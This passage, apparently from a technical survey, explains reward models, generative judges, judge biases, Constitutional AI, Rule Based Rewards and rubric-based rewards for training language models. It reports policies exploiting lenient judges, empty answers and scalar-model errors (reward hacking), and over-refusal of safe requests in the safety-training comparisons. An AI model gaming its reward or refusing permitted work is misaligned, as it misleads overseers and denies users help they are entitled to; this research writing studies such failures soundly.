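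An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the solution will end in a correct answer. Each training solution needs only one label, correct or incorrect, which is copied to every token. As a result, sound steps in a failed solution are labeled incorrect, and lucky guesses are labeled correct.

A process reward model instead gives a score at the end of each reasoning step. Labellers typically mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the loss for a step is −log of the probability the model gave to that step's label. A developer can score a whole solution by averaging the step scores or by using the lowest one, so that many good steps don't offset a bad one. Lambert notes that the labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it leads towards a solution.

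The drawback is that a solution with 12 steps needs 12 judgements instead of one, often from someone who can follow the mathematics. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, call step-by-step labelling prohibitively expensive in many practical settings. A program can estimate a step's value by generating many continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer, but with eight continuations per step, a 12-step solution requires 96.

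Zhou and colleagues derive scores for partial answers from labels on whole answers. They treat a partial answer as worth the average of its possible continuations, weighted by probability, so adding an almost certain token should barely change the score. Their method gives every partial answer the label of the full answer and pushes the scores of neighbouring positions together more strongly where the next token was more probable. They added it to GRM, a reward model design that also trains the network to keep its ability to generate text. With 40,000 training pairs, this raised the average RewardBench score from 73.0 to 75.8, so the method also improved the scoring of complete answers.

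Nikulkov's method, published in 2026, trains the output at every token to predict the final score. It adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

1. the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score;
2. the squared difference between the score at each token and the score at the next one.

In both cases the program treats the later score as fixed, so the early predictions move towards it. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy halfway through the answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy at the end stayed at about 93.5%. With 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy at the halfway point rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, the model scored a list of Fibonacci numbers that contained 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered because the later numbers were correct.

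These methods don't yet replace step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the errors in mathematical solutions, an 8-billion-parameter version of Nikulkov's model scored 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best earlier method without step labels. A model trained on step labels scored 78.3, but it also had 72 billion parameters, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. A predicted final score can also stay high after a false step if later steps are likely to make up for it, whereas a step label would mark the mistake.

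The method has a more immediate use in PPO, where the value function makes the same kind of prediction. Nikulkov used one model as both the reward model and the value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19% without reducing policy quality.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model's scores also depend on what its base model learned before it saw any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained reward models on both bases with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version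 to variations of "Freedom".

Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were medium-sized. They also appeared in the probabilities the original language models gave the same words, both before and after instruction training, so they didn't originate in the preference data.

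Christian and colleagues tested whether more preference data would remove the difference by training reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of it. But models built on Qwen still differed from models built on the other two bases after 100,000 pairs, and a gap remained between two GRM models trained on more than 630,000. GRM's design may preserve more of the base model, so the GRM result doesn't show that ordinary training would need as much data.

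The experiments test only one-word answers, so they don't measure how much these preferences change a policy's longer answers. The preferences probably persist because few preference pairs involve a choice between love and freedom, and training tends to leave the base model's ranking in place when the data contains few relevant comparisons. Using a reward model from a different family isn't a simple fix, because Malik and colleagues found that PPO often works much worse when the reward model and the policy have different origins.

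## Training a judge that reasons before it scores

A scalar reward model computes its score in one pass through the network, so it cannot work through a calculation step by step. A generative reward model, which is a judge trained for scoring, writes an assessment first and can then base its score on that assessment.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe how DeepSeek built one. The judge receives a conversation, one or more answers, and four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. It then writes:

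1. further criteria for this particular prompt, which the paper calls principles, each with a weight;
2. an analysis of the answers against those criteria;
3. a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer, in a fixed format.

For one coding problem, the judge gave 40% of the weight to correctness, 30% to structure and readability, 20% to edge cases and 10% to efficiency. A program extracts the judge's scores, but no program applies these weights, so they influence the scores only through the text the judge writes.

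### How DeepSeek trained its judge

An early experiment showed that good principles help and that untrained models don't reliably write them. On difficult chat comparisons from RewardBench, Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with its own. It reached 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep only those that had led to a correct verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. Filtering requires the correct verdict, which isn't available for a new pair of answers, so the team trained the judge to write useful principles itself.

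In the first stage, an older DeepSeek model wrote three judgements for each set of answers. The team discarded judgements that picked the wrong answer, and dropped a set as too easy if all three judgements were right. For some sets, the team also put the correct choice in the prompt, though the resulting judgements sometimes skipped the reasoning. The team then trained Gemma-2-27B on 186,000 of the remaining judgements and about a million general instruction examples.

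The second stage used GRPO, with the judge as the policy. The judge wrote four judgements of each set, and a program rewarded each one:

reward = +1 if the answer labelled best has the highest score, with no tie; −1 otherwise

For a single answer with a checkable result, the judge's score had to match the label, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. This reward does not assess the principles or the critique. Training makes them more likely only when they lead to the right verdict, so a judge can learn to be accurate without learning to give its real reasons. The team also needed a strong KL penalty, because the judge collapsed on some types of test when the penalty was weaker.

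Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the reward-model benchmarks from 68.8% to 69.9%. A version that wrote no principles reached 67.5%. Without the first stage's judgements, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%.

### Voting over several judgements

A judge can write different principles and reach a different score each time it judges the same answer, whereas a scalar model always returns the same number. Liu and colleagues therefore sample several judgements, shuffle the order of the answers each time and add up the scores. In one example, the judge compared two JavaScript programs for a number sequence, only one of which was correct. The first judgement found a mistake in both and gave each 8. The next two gave the correct program 9 and 10 and the faulty one 5 and 7, so the correct program won 27 to 20.

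Average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sampled judgement to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. A single judgement scored 69.9% when the judge always chose the most probable next token, which takes no more compute than sampling one judgement. Using 32 judgements improved on that by about one percentage point.

Filtering the votes raised accuracy more, to 72.0% with eight samples and 72.8% with 32. The team trained a scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement was correct, and counted only the half of the judgements that it scored highest. In the JavaScript example, it gave the mistaken judgement −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7.

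Written reasoning did not help on every kind of task. On pairs where one answer was verifiably correct, the judge scored 59.8%, compared with 66.7% for a scalar model of the same size with compatible training data. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge scored 69.0% and the scalar model 57.9%. When the researchers gave the judge the correct solutions to the verifiable problems, its accuracy rose to 91.6%. The judge was evidently much better at recognising a match with a known solution than at working out the solution itself.

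### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one, while a single-answer judge scores each answer without seeing the others. DeepSeek's judge usually reads the answers together but gives each one its own score.

Comparing answers side by side makes small differences easier to find, and preference data already comes in pairs. But comparing every pair takes more judgements than scoring each answer separately: 28 instead of eight when GRPO uses eight answers to a prompt. Developers must then convert the wins and losses into scores.

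*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a single-answer judge from preference pairs, without absolute marks, which are scarce. For each pair, the judge critiques and scores the better answer four times and, separately, the worse answer four times. A judgement of the better answer earns +1 if its score is above the worse answer's average, and −1 otherwise. A judgement of the worse answer earns +1 if its score is below the better answer's average, and −1 otherwise. If the worse answer's scores are 5, 6, 6 and 7, their average is 6, so a judgement that gives the better answer 8 earns +1 and one that gives it 5 earns −1. For strong preferences, the score must clear the average by an extra margin.

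The team also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability itself as the reward, and training collapsed. That reward kept growing as the scores moved further apart, so it rewarded the judge for pushing them to the extremes even after it had ranked the pair correctly. The simpler rule gives no extra reward for a wider gap once the order is right.

*IRPM* compares three 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same 21,000 pairs. The scalar model averaged 71.6% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the single-answer judge 77.1% and the pairwise judge 77.7%. RM-Bench tests for subtle errors and resistance to style, while JudgeBench contains difficult questions with objective answers. The two judges were close on average, but the pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench and worse on JudgeBench. An 8-billion-parameter version that wrote only a score was 2.4 points less accurate than one that also wrote a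 critique.

Single-answer judges produce more ties, which give the policy nothing to learn from in GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two judgements cut the tie rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut it to 0.47%, while accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%.

Song and colleagues also measured training time on the same hardware, using RM-R1 as the pairwise judge:

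| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours of reinforcement learning | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 21 | 38 | 133 seconds |
| Single-answer judge | 82 | 47 | 210 seconds |
| Pairwise judge | 60 | 108 | 560 seconds |

The single-answer judge took longest to train but saved 61 hours in the reinforcement learning run that followed, and a developer who reuses it saves that time again. As the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%. This was higher than with a released scalar model or with RRM, another pairwise judge. With four votes per answer, which took about as much compute as the pairwise judges, the policy reached 56.6% and also outperformed the one trained with RM-R1.

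Other teams have reached similar designs. *PaTaRM* (2025) and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) both reward a judge that sees each answer alone for scoring the preferred one higher. *CE-RM* (2026) does the same with about 29,000 pairs, chosen because a small model ranked them correctly in no more than 60% of attempts. For image generation, *Think Before You Score* (2026) also recommends training on pairs but scoring each image alone, partly because a pairwise judge can give contradictory rewards when the order of the images changes.

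### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to give a verdict either immediately or after reasoning. At 8 billion parameters, the model took 0.12 seconds to judge a pair immediately and 27 seconds to judge it after reasoning.

The model first computes the probability that its next token will be A or B, the labels of the two answers. A program then checks two signs of confidence. One is the gap between the two probabilities:

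gap = |probability of A − probability of B|

The other is how little probability goes to irrelevant tokens. If both measures fall below their thresholds, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers step-by-step reasoning. The threshold for the gap is 0.642. A split of 95% to 5% gives a gap of 0.90, so the verdict stands. A split of 70% to 30% gives a gap of 0.40, so the model reasons step by step if the other measure is also below its threshold.

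Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the model averaged 77.6% when it always gave an immediate verdict, 84.2% when it always reasoned first and 84.3% when it mixed the two. Mixing used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning and cut the average time per pair from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. When mixing, the model skipped reasoning on 5,687 of 14,632 pairs and got 214 of those wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the 214.

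The time saved depends on how hard the pairs are. Time fell by 44% on RewardBench but by only 9.5% on JudgeBench, where the model was rarely confident. Reasoning also introduced errors. On 18.1% of JudgeBench pairs, the immediate verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong, while the opposite happened on 25.7%. A program that always chose the right mode would score 90.3% there, against the mixture's 73.0%, so better rules for choosing between modes could improve accuracy as well as save time.

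A scalar model can come close to this result with enough data. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same 8-billion-parameter base, averaged 83.2%. It scored slightly higher than the mixture on RewardBench and JudgeBench but 5.3 points lower on RM-Bench. It was trained on millions of preference pairs, while the mixture needed only 20,000. However, Wu and colleagues tested the mixture only on pairwise comparisons, so using it to score groups of answers in GRPO would bring back the extra computation of comparing many pairs.

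### Errors that judges make, and how to correct them

**Answer order.** Pairwise judges may favour an answer because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the same question doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their biased choices, so both had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95.

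Errors favoring the first answer and errors favoring the second can also cancel out in an average, so developers should count how often the verdict changes when they swap the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a small bias in the chat comparisons that Norman and colleagues used. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 cases where order affected the model's verdict, and in 87% of them the model chose whichever answer came second.

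The usual correction for position bias is to show the judge the answers in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie, which doubles the number of calls. If the judge already votes several times, shuffling the answers between votes, as DeepSeek does, spreads the bias across both answers without extra calls. Scoring each answer alone removes position bias.

**Preference for its own answers.** Judges often rate their own answers higher, but those answers may really be better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) controlled for this with tests that a program could check. It compared how often a judge passed outputs that had failed a test when the outputs were its own and when they came from unrelated models. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated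 models. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were right, so the ratio compares two fairly rare errors. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for some judges.

Evidence of self-preference is mixed on tasks without a programmatic check. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges rated their own selections higher than others', but no significant self-preference remained after controlling for quality. By contrast, every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Some apparent favouritism may come from difficult questions, since a model that gets a question wrong may also miss the mistake when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing a judge's self-preference with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar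 ability.

Hiding the author's name barely helps, and revealing it in the medical study slightly reduced the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. They also found the bias much stronger in pairwise comparison than in single-answer scoring. In GRPO, a bonus that a judge gives equally to all of the policy's answers cancels out, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The greater danger is probably that a judge from the policy's own family overlooks that family's typical mistakes, so adding a judge from another family is a reasonable precaution.

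Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in general chat (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a clear preference for longer medical answers. The general-chat result comes from one set of instructions, and the correlation doesn't control for answer quality, so it doesn't show that a judge will ignore length elsewhere. Developers can test for length bias by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its score rises.

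*IRPM*'s prompt tells the judge to ignore length, but the paper doesn't measure the effect of that instruction. Zhou, Ji and colleagues tested a different correction in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*. Their reward model learns to rewrite a rejected answer as the preferred one, and the policy loses reward for tokens that depart from the rewrite. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise dialogues, its summaries became 10% longer with an ordinary scalar reward and about 1% longer with the rewriting model's reward.

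**Empty answers.** Judges sometimes give credit to answers with no content, such as a blank reply or one that promises a solution and then stops. A policy could learn to produce these during reinforcement learning because they are easy to write. A short program can catch blank replies before they reach the judge. Developers can add less obvious examples to the judge's training data and tests, with the lowest score as the correct result.

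### Choosing a scalar model, a judge or a mixture

When a correct solution is available but a program can't recognise every form it might take, the judge should receive the solution along with the answer it is scoring, because this helped DeepSeek's judge a lot.

A scalar model suits large training runs on familiar tasks with plenty of reliable preference data. It takes the least compute to run, and Skywork's results show that good data can close most of the accuracy gap. A judge is better when there are only tens of thousands of preference pairs, when the criteria change often, or when developers need to read why an answer scored badly. For reinforcement learning, the judge should normally score one answer at a time, with a few votes if ties are common. A pairwise judge is more practical for choosing between a few finished models, which takes few comparisons.

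A mixture makes sense when many cases are easy and the quick model's confidence reliably identifies them. Developers can check this on a few hundred labelled examples by counting the confident mistakes that reasoning would have corrected. If most cases trigger reasoning, as on JudgeBench, the mixture saves little. Developers can also use different scorers at different stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on training chatbots that play characters, uses a single-answer scalar model to guide reinforcement learning, then evaluates the policy with both that model and a pairwise one. If the policy has learned to exploit the scalar model's mistakes, the same exploits are less likely to work on the pairwise model.

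## Writing rules and rubrics for a judge to apply

DeepSeek's judge wrote its own criteria for each prompt, so nobody could review them before training. Developers can instead write the criteria themselves, or check criteria that a model has written for them. The first systems of this kind used a few general principles, while newer ones use many narrow statements that a judge marks one at a time.

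### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices, guided by 16 written principles that they called a constitution. One principle is to pick the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chose between them using one principle. The team used the probabilities the feedback model gave the two answers as the label, which worked much better than recording only its choice. The team then trained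 one scalar reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a policy trained on human labels for both qualities. The new policy also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the team told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones. The people who provided the older labels had no such instruction, so they probably rewarded evasion.

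With too much training, the policy became harsh or added stock phrases such as "valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. But a new principle takes effect only after the feedback model has relabelled the data and the team has retrained the reward model. General principles also leave the definition of harm to the feedback model.

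### Rule Based Rewards

In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI addressed both problems by splitting a safety policy into narrow yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions, and using them directly in the reward. If a user asks for criminal advice, the policy might call for a short apology and a plain refusal, without a lecture. The matching propositions include "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental".

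A judge, which the paper calls a grader, reads the answer with instructions and examples for one proposition and outputs yes or no. A program takes the probability of "yes" as a feature. It also combines propositions into five classes, from ideal replies to those with disallowed content, and uses the probability of each class as a further feature. Depending on the type of request, there are 18 to 23 features. The reward adds them to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

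total reward = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

To set the weights, the team generated four answers to each prompt. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the disallowed content. The written rules determine their order, so nobody has to label them. For each pair of answers, the fitting program then minimises:

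loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by one point. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the weights have to compensate for that score's mistakes. If the helpfulness model scores instructions for a crime 3 points higher than a polite refusal, the rules must score the refusal 4 points higher than the instructions. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request were enough. Weights the researchers set by hand generally led to more over-refusal.

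The method still needs some human work. The researchers labelled 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions. It also needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

The main test compared three policies on how often they avoided unsafe content and how often they answered safe requests. Researchers on the team graded the answers without knowing which policy had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it is low if either rate is low.

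| Safety signal in training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over the human-feedback baseline comes entirely from fewer refusals of safe requests. The lead over the helpfulness-only policy is small, at 1.3 points (standard errors 0.7 and 0.8), but only 70 of the 353 test prompts called for a refusal. On 790 real user prompts that a moderation model flagged as unsafe, automated grading found that the helpfulness-only policy avoided unsafe content 69.3% of the time, the rule-based policy 96.0% and the human-label policy 99.8%. A developer who cares most about dangerous requests might therefore still choose the human labels.

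Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective work such as essays. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and leaving qualities such as coherence to a model trained on preferences.

### The rubric formula

OpenAI's rules covered a few types of request. From 2025, researchers began writing a separate rubric for every training prompt, which extends the method to questions in medicine and science. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give wanted criteria positive weights and unwanted ones negative weights, and calculate:

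reward = (weights of wanted criteria met + absolute weights of unwanted criteria avoided) ÷ total absolute weight

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric might contain:

1. warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 3);
2. advises asking a pharmacist or doctor and names a safer painkiller (weight 2);
3. tells the patient to stop taking warfarin (weight −2).

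One answer warns about bleeding and suggests calling a pharmacist, but names no other painkiller. It meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third, so it scores (3 + 0 + 2) ÷ 7, or 0.71. A lenient judge that accepts the pharmacist suggestion for the second criterion would give it 1.0, and the policy could not earn a higher reward by improving the answer.

Such leniency is common. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%; in science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, agreed with the majority verdict on about 92% of criteria in both fields. In the training runs that followed, about a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer had supplied only one, and a policy can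 learn to exploit errors like these.

Splitting such criteria makes them easier to judge. With separate items for the pharmacist and the painkiller, each worth 1, the warfarin answer would score 6/7, or 0.86, and the judge would have less room to give undeserved credit. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective criteria that each cover a single aspect, partly because undeserved credit often does more damage in reinforcement learning than undeserved rejection. Another option is partial credit, as in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), where a judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and a program takes the median of three runs.

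Developers can also test or train the judge on individual criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) supplies 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on research reports and coding work. It averages a judge's accuracy on met criteria with its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that marks everything as met scores 50%. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), annotators marked every criterion and explained each verdict, and the researchers fine-tuned a judge on the results.

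Even when every verdict is correct, the sum can give two answers the same score when one is far more dangerous. Another answer might warn about bleeding, mention the pharmacist, name a safer painkiller and then tell the patient to stop taking warfarin. It scores (3 + 2 + 0) ÷ 7, again 0.71. Changing the third weight to −6 would separate the two answers, at 0.82 and 0.45. For an error that no other merit can excuse, a program can set the whole reward to zero. Unwanted criteria also give credit for doing nothing, so a blank reply earns 2/7, or 0.29, under the original weights.

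Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1 for every prompt. It doesn't change the advantages in standard GRPO, which already divides by the group's standard deviation. In versions that drop that step, prompts with longer rubrics would produce larger updates without dividing by the total weight.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed points with a statistical model of the kind exam boards use. The model estimates an answer's overall quality from the pattern of verdicts, taking into account how well each criterion separates the current answers. On hard medical and science criteria, this gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over GRPO with ordinary rubric scoring, and it can also reduce calls to the judge. The approach assumes that meeting any criterion is a sign of higher quality on one shared scale, so it suits rubrics whose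 criteria don't conflict.

### Where rubrics come from

Experts can write rubrics, but this is slow when every prompt needs its own. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. In one medical example, a patient with severe acid build-up in the blood needs sodium bicarbonate. The essential items are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. Less important items include explaining why the first dose should be only part of the calculated total.

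The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO and compared two ways of using the rubrics. In one, GPT-4o-mini marked each item and a program added up the weights. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second did better overall. Compared with a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria for all prompts did worse than prompt-specific rubrics.

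GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, so the gain there may come from the policy learning to satisfy that judge in particular. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is firmer evidence that the policy improved, because its questions have fixed answers.

A further experiment trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, which separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

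| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, achieved about two-thirds of the total gain. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the generated ones, even though the test used physicians' criteria. Without reference answers, scores ranged only from 31.1% to 34.2% across six models that wrote the rubrics. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from good reference answers than from a stronger rubric writer.

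Adding importance labels or pitfalls to the rubrics did not measurably improve the policies. They scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.2% without pitfalls and 38.8% without importance labels, but only 34.9% with the essential items alone. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls didn't help because models have difficulty anticipating the errors that matter. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault (failing to mention a risk), while one in a chemistry rubric describes avoiding a fault. A program that gives both the same sign will score one of them backwards, so developers should choose one convention and check every item against it.

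Looking at actual answers helps a model write better criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* found that checklists were more objective and better separated when the model writing them saw candidate answers of varying quality. *CDRRM* (2026) derives criteria by comparing the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, partly to avoid overlapping items, which count the same merit twice. When experts have written rubrics for some prompts, developers can, as *AdvancedIF* does, measure what share of the generated criteria the experts also listed and what share of the experts' criteria the model found.

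Some newer systems update the criteria as the policy changes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* warns that this can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift with the policy they are used to judge.

### Turning a constitution into weighted items

Prompt-specific rubrics barely measure a model's general character, such as how it balances caution against helpfulness. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 into a single large rubric for adjusting one behaviour at a time.

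Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into sections and wrote items for each section. Every item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scoring scale and grading notes. One item measures how far a clever argument moves the model towards crossing an absolute limit. The score is 0 if the model holds firm, 1 if it concedes ground in words and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close. Another model then scored sample answers repeatedly, and AI editors revised the items that it applied inconsistently. They also split items that mixed two behaviours. For example, they split "Political balance" into one item for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning ones.

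Sycophancy needed a different kind of test because the praise in an answer may be deserved. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the same model and compares the two answers. If the model rates a proof 3 out of 5 for a user who dislikes it, but 5 when the user gives no opinion, the grader records a shift towards the user's opinion. The researchers tested for discrimination in a similar way, by removing demographic details.

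The full rubric has 329 items. The experiments used 89, consisting of those whose scores varied enough to be informative and those that the researchers planned to adjust. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 89 × score 89)

To estimate the starting weights, the researchers took each model they planned to train (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) and had it score a set of candidate answers on every item. The same model then read the whole constitution and ranked the answers by repeatedly picking the best one left. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, connects these choices to the rewards:

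probability of picking an answer = e^(its reward) ÷ sum of e^(reward) over the remaining answers

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 0.67 probability of being ranked best. The second then has a 0.73 probability of beating the third, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.49. The fitting program found the weights that maximized the probability of about 800 such rankings.

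The researchers then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each training prompt and fine-tuned the model on those answers. They found that:

- **Political lean** moved as intended. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the one on liberal arguments by the same amount made all three models' answers more conservative, including on seven topics left out of training. The adjusted models covered a range similar to that of existing models.
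- **Helpfulness** rose when the researchers increased its weight, but so did harmfulness. They had chosen prompts for which the more helpful answer was also less safe, so the result doesn't show that helpfulness has this cost on ordinary requests.
- **Sycophancy** fell when they penalised it. The models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user liked it, including for arguments, a type of text that was not in the training data.

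The adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weight made some of the most conservative models, especially Gemma, more liberal. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the starting weight fitted to Gemma's rankings for that behaviour was positive, so the reward would have encouraged it. This would have been hard to notice in a scalar reward model, but here the researchers could read the weight and change it. They also tried a version that prevented desirable behaviours from getting negative weights and undesirable ones from getting positive weights, with similar results.

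In a final experiment, the researchers altered job-recommendation labels to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric can record that a model treats men and women differently but not which group benefits, so it cannot directly reward a stereotype. However, its weights were also fitted to unaltered rankings from the other three tasks, while the ordinary models were fine-tuned only on the altered labels. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the rubric itself protects against bias.

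The method takes a lot of grading, with roughly 2.35 million item scores for Gemma alone. It also hasn't been tested with reinforcement learning, because the models learned from fixed sets of candidate answers and couldn't search for new ways to raise the score. Gaebler and colleagues note that the method can't directly control any behaviour missing from the rubric.

### When a program should replace a criterion

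A programmatic check should replace a criterion when the correct result has a definite form that a program can find and compare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), every criterion has a tag that sends it either to a judge or to a program that checks one type of value, such as a mathematical expression, a time, a list or a box around an object in an image. The model that writes the rubric can choose only from the tags allowed for that task, which prevents it from assigning a check that doesn't fit the task.

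In the bicarbonate rubric, a program can check that the recommended dose is about 150 milliequivalents, but a judge has to decide whether the answer explains why a partial dose is safer. The program also has to identify which number is the recommendation, because a correct answer may mention the full calculated amount of 780 milliequivalents while warning against giving it all at once. Asking the policy to put its final dose in a fixed place solves this.

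Running software tests can be impractical because each task needs its own environment, and weak tests may not distinguish a good fix from a poor one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) has an AI agent explore the code and write criteria specific to it, so that a judge can score proposed fixes without running them. Where reliable tests already exist, they should still determine whether the code works, and the rubric can cover what they miss, such as whether a fix follows the project's conventions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which training with both programmatic rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions produced better results than training with either alone.

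## Combining helpfulness, safety and user approval in one reward

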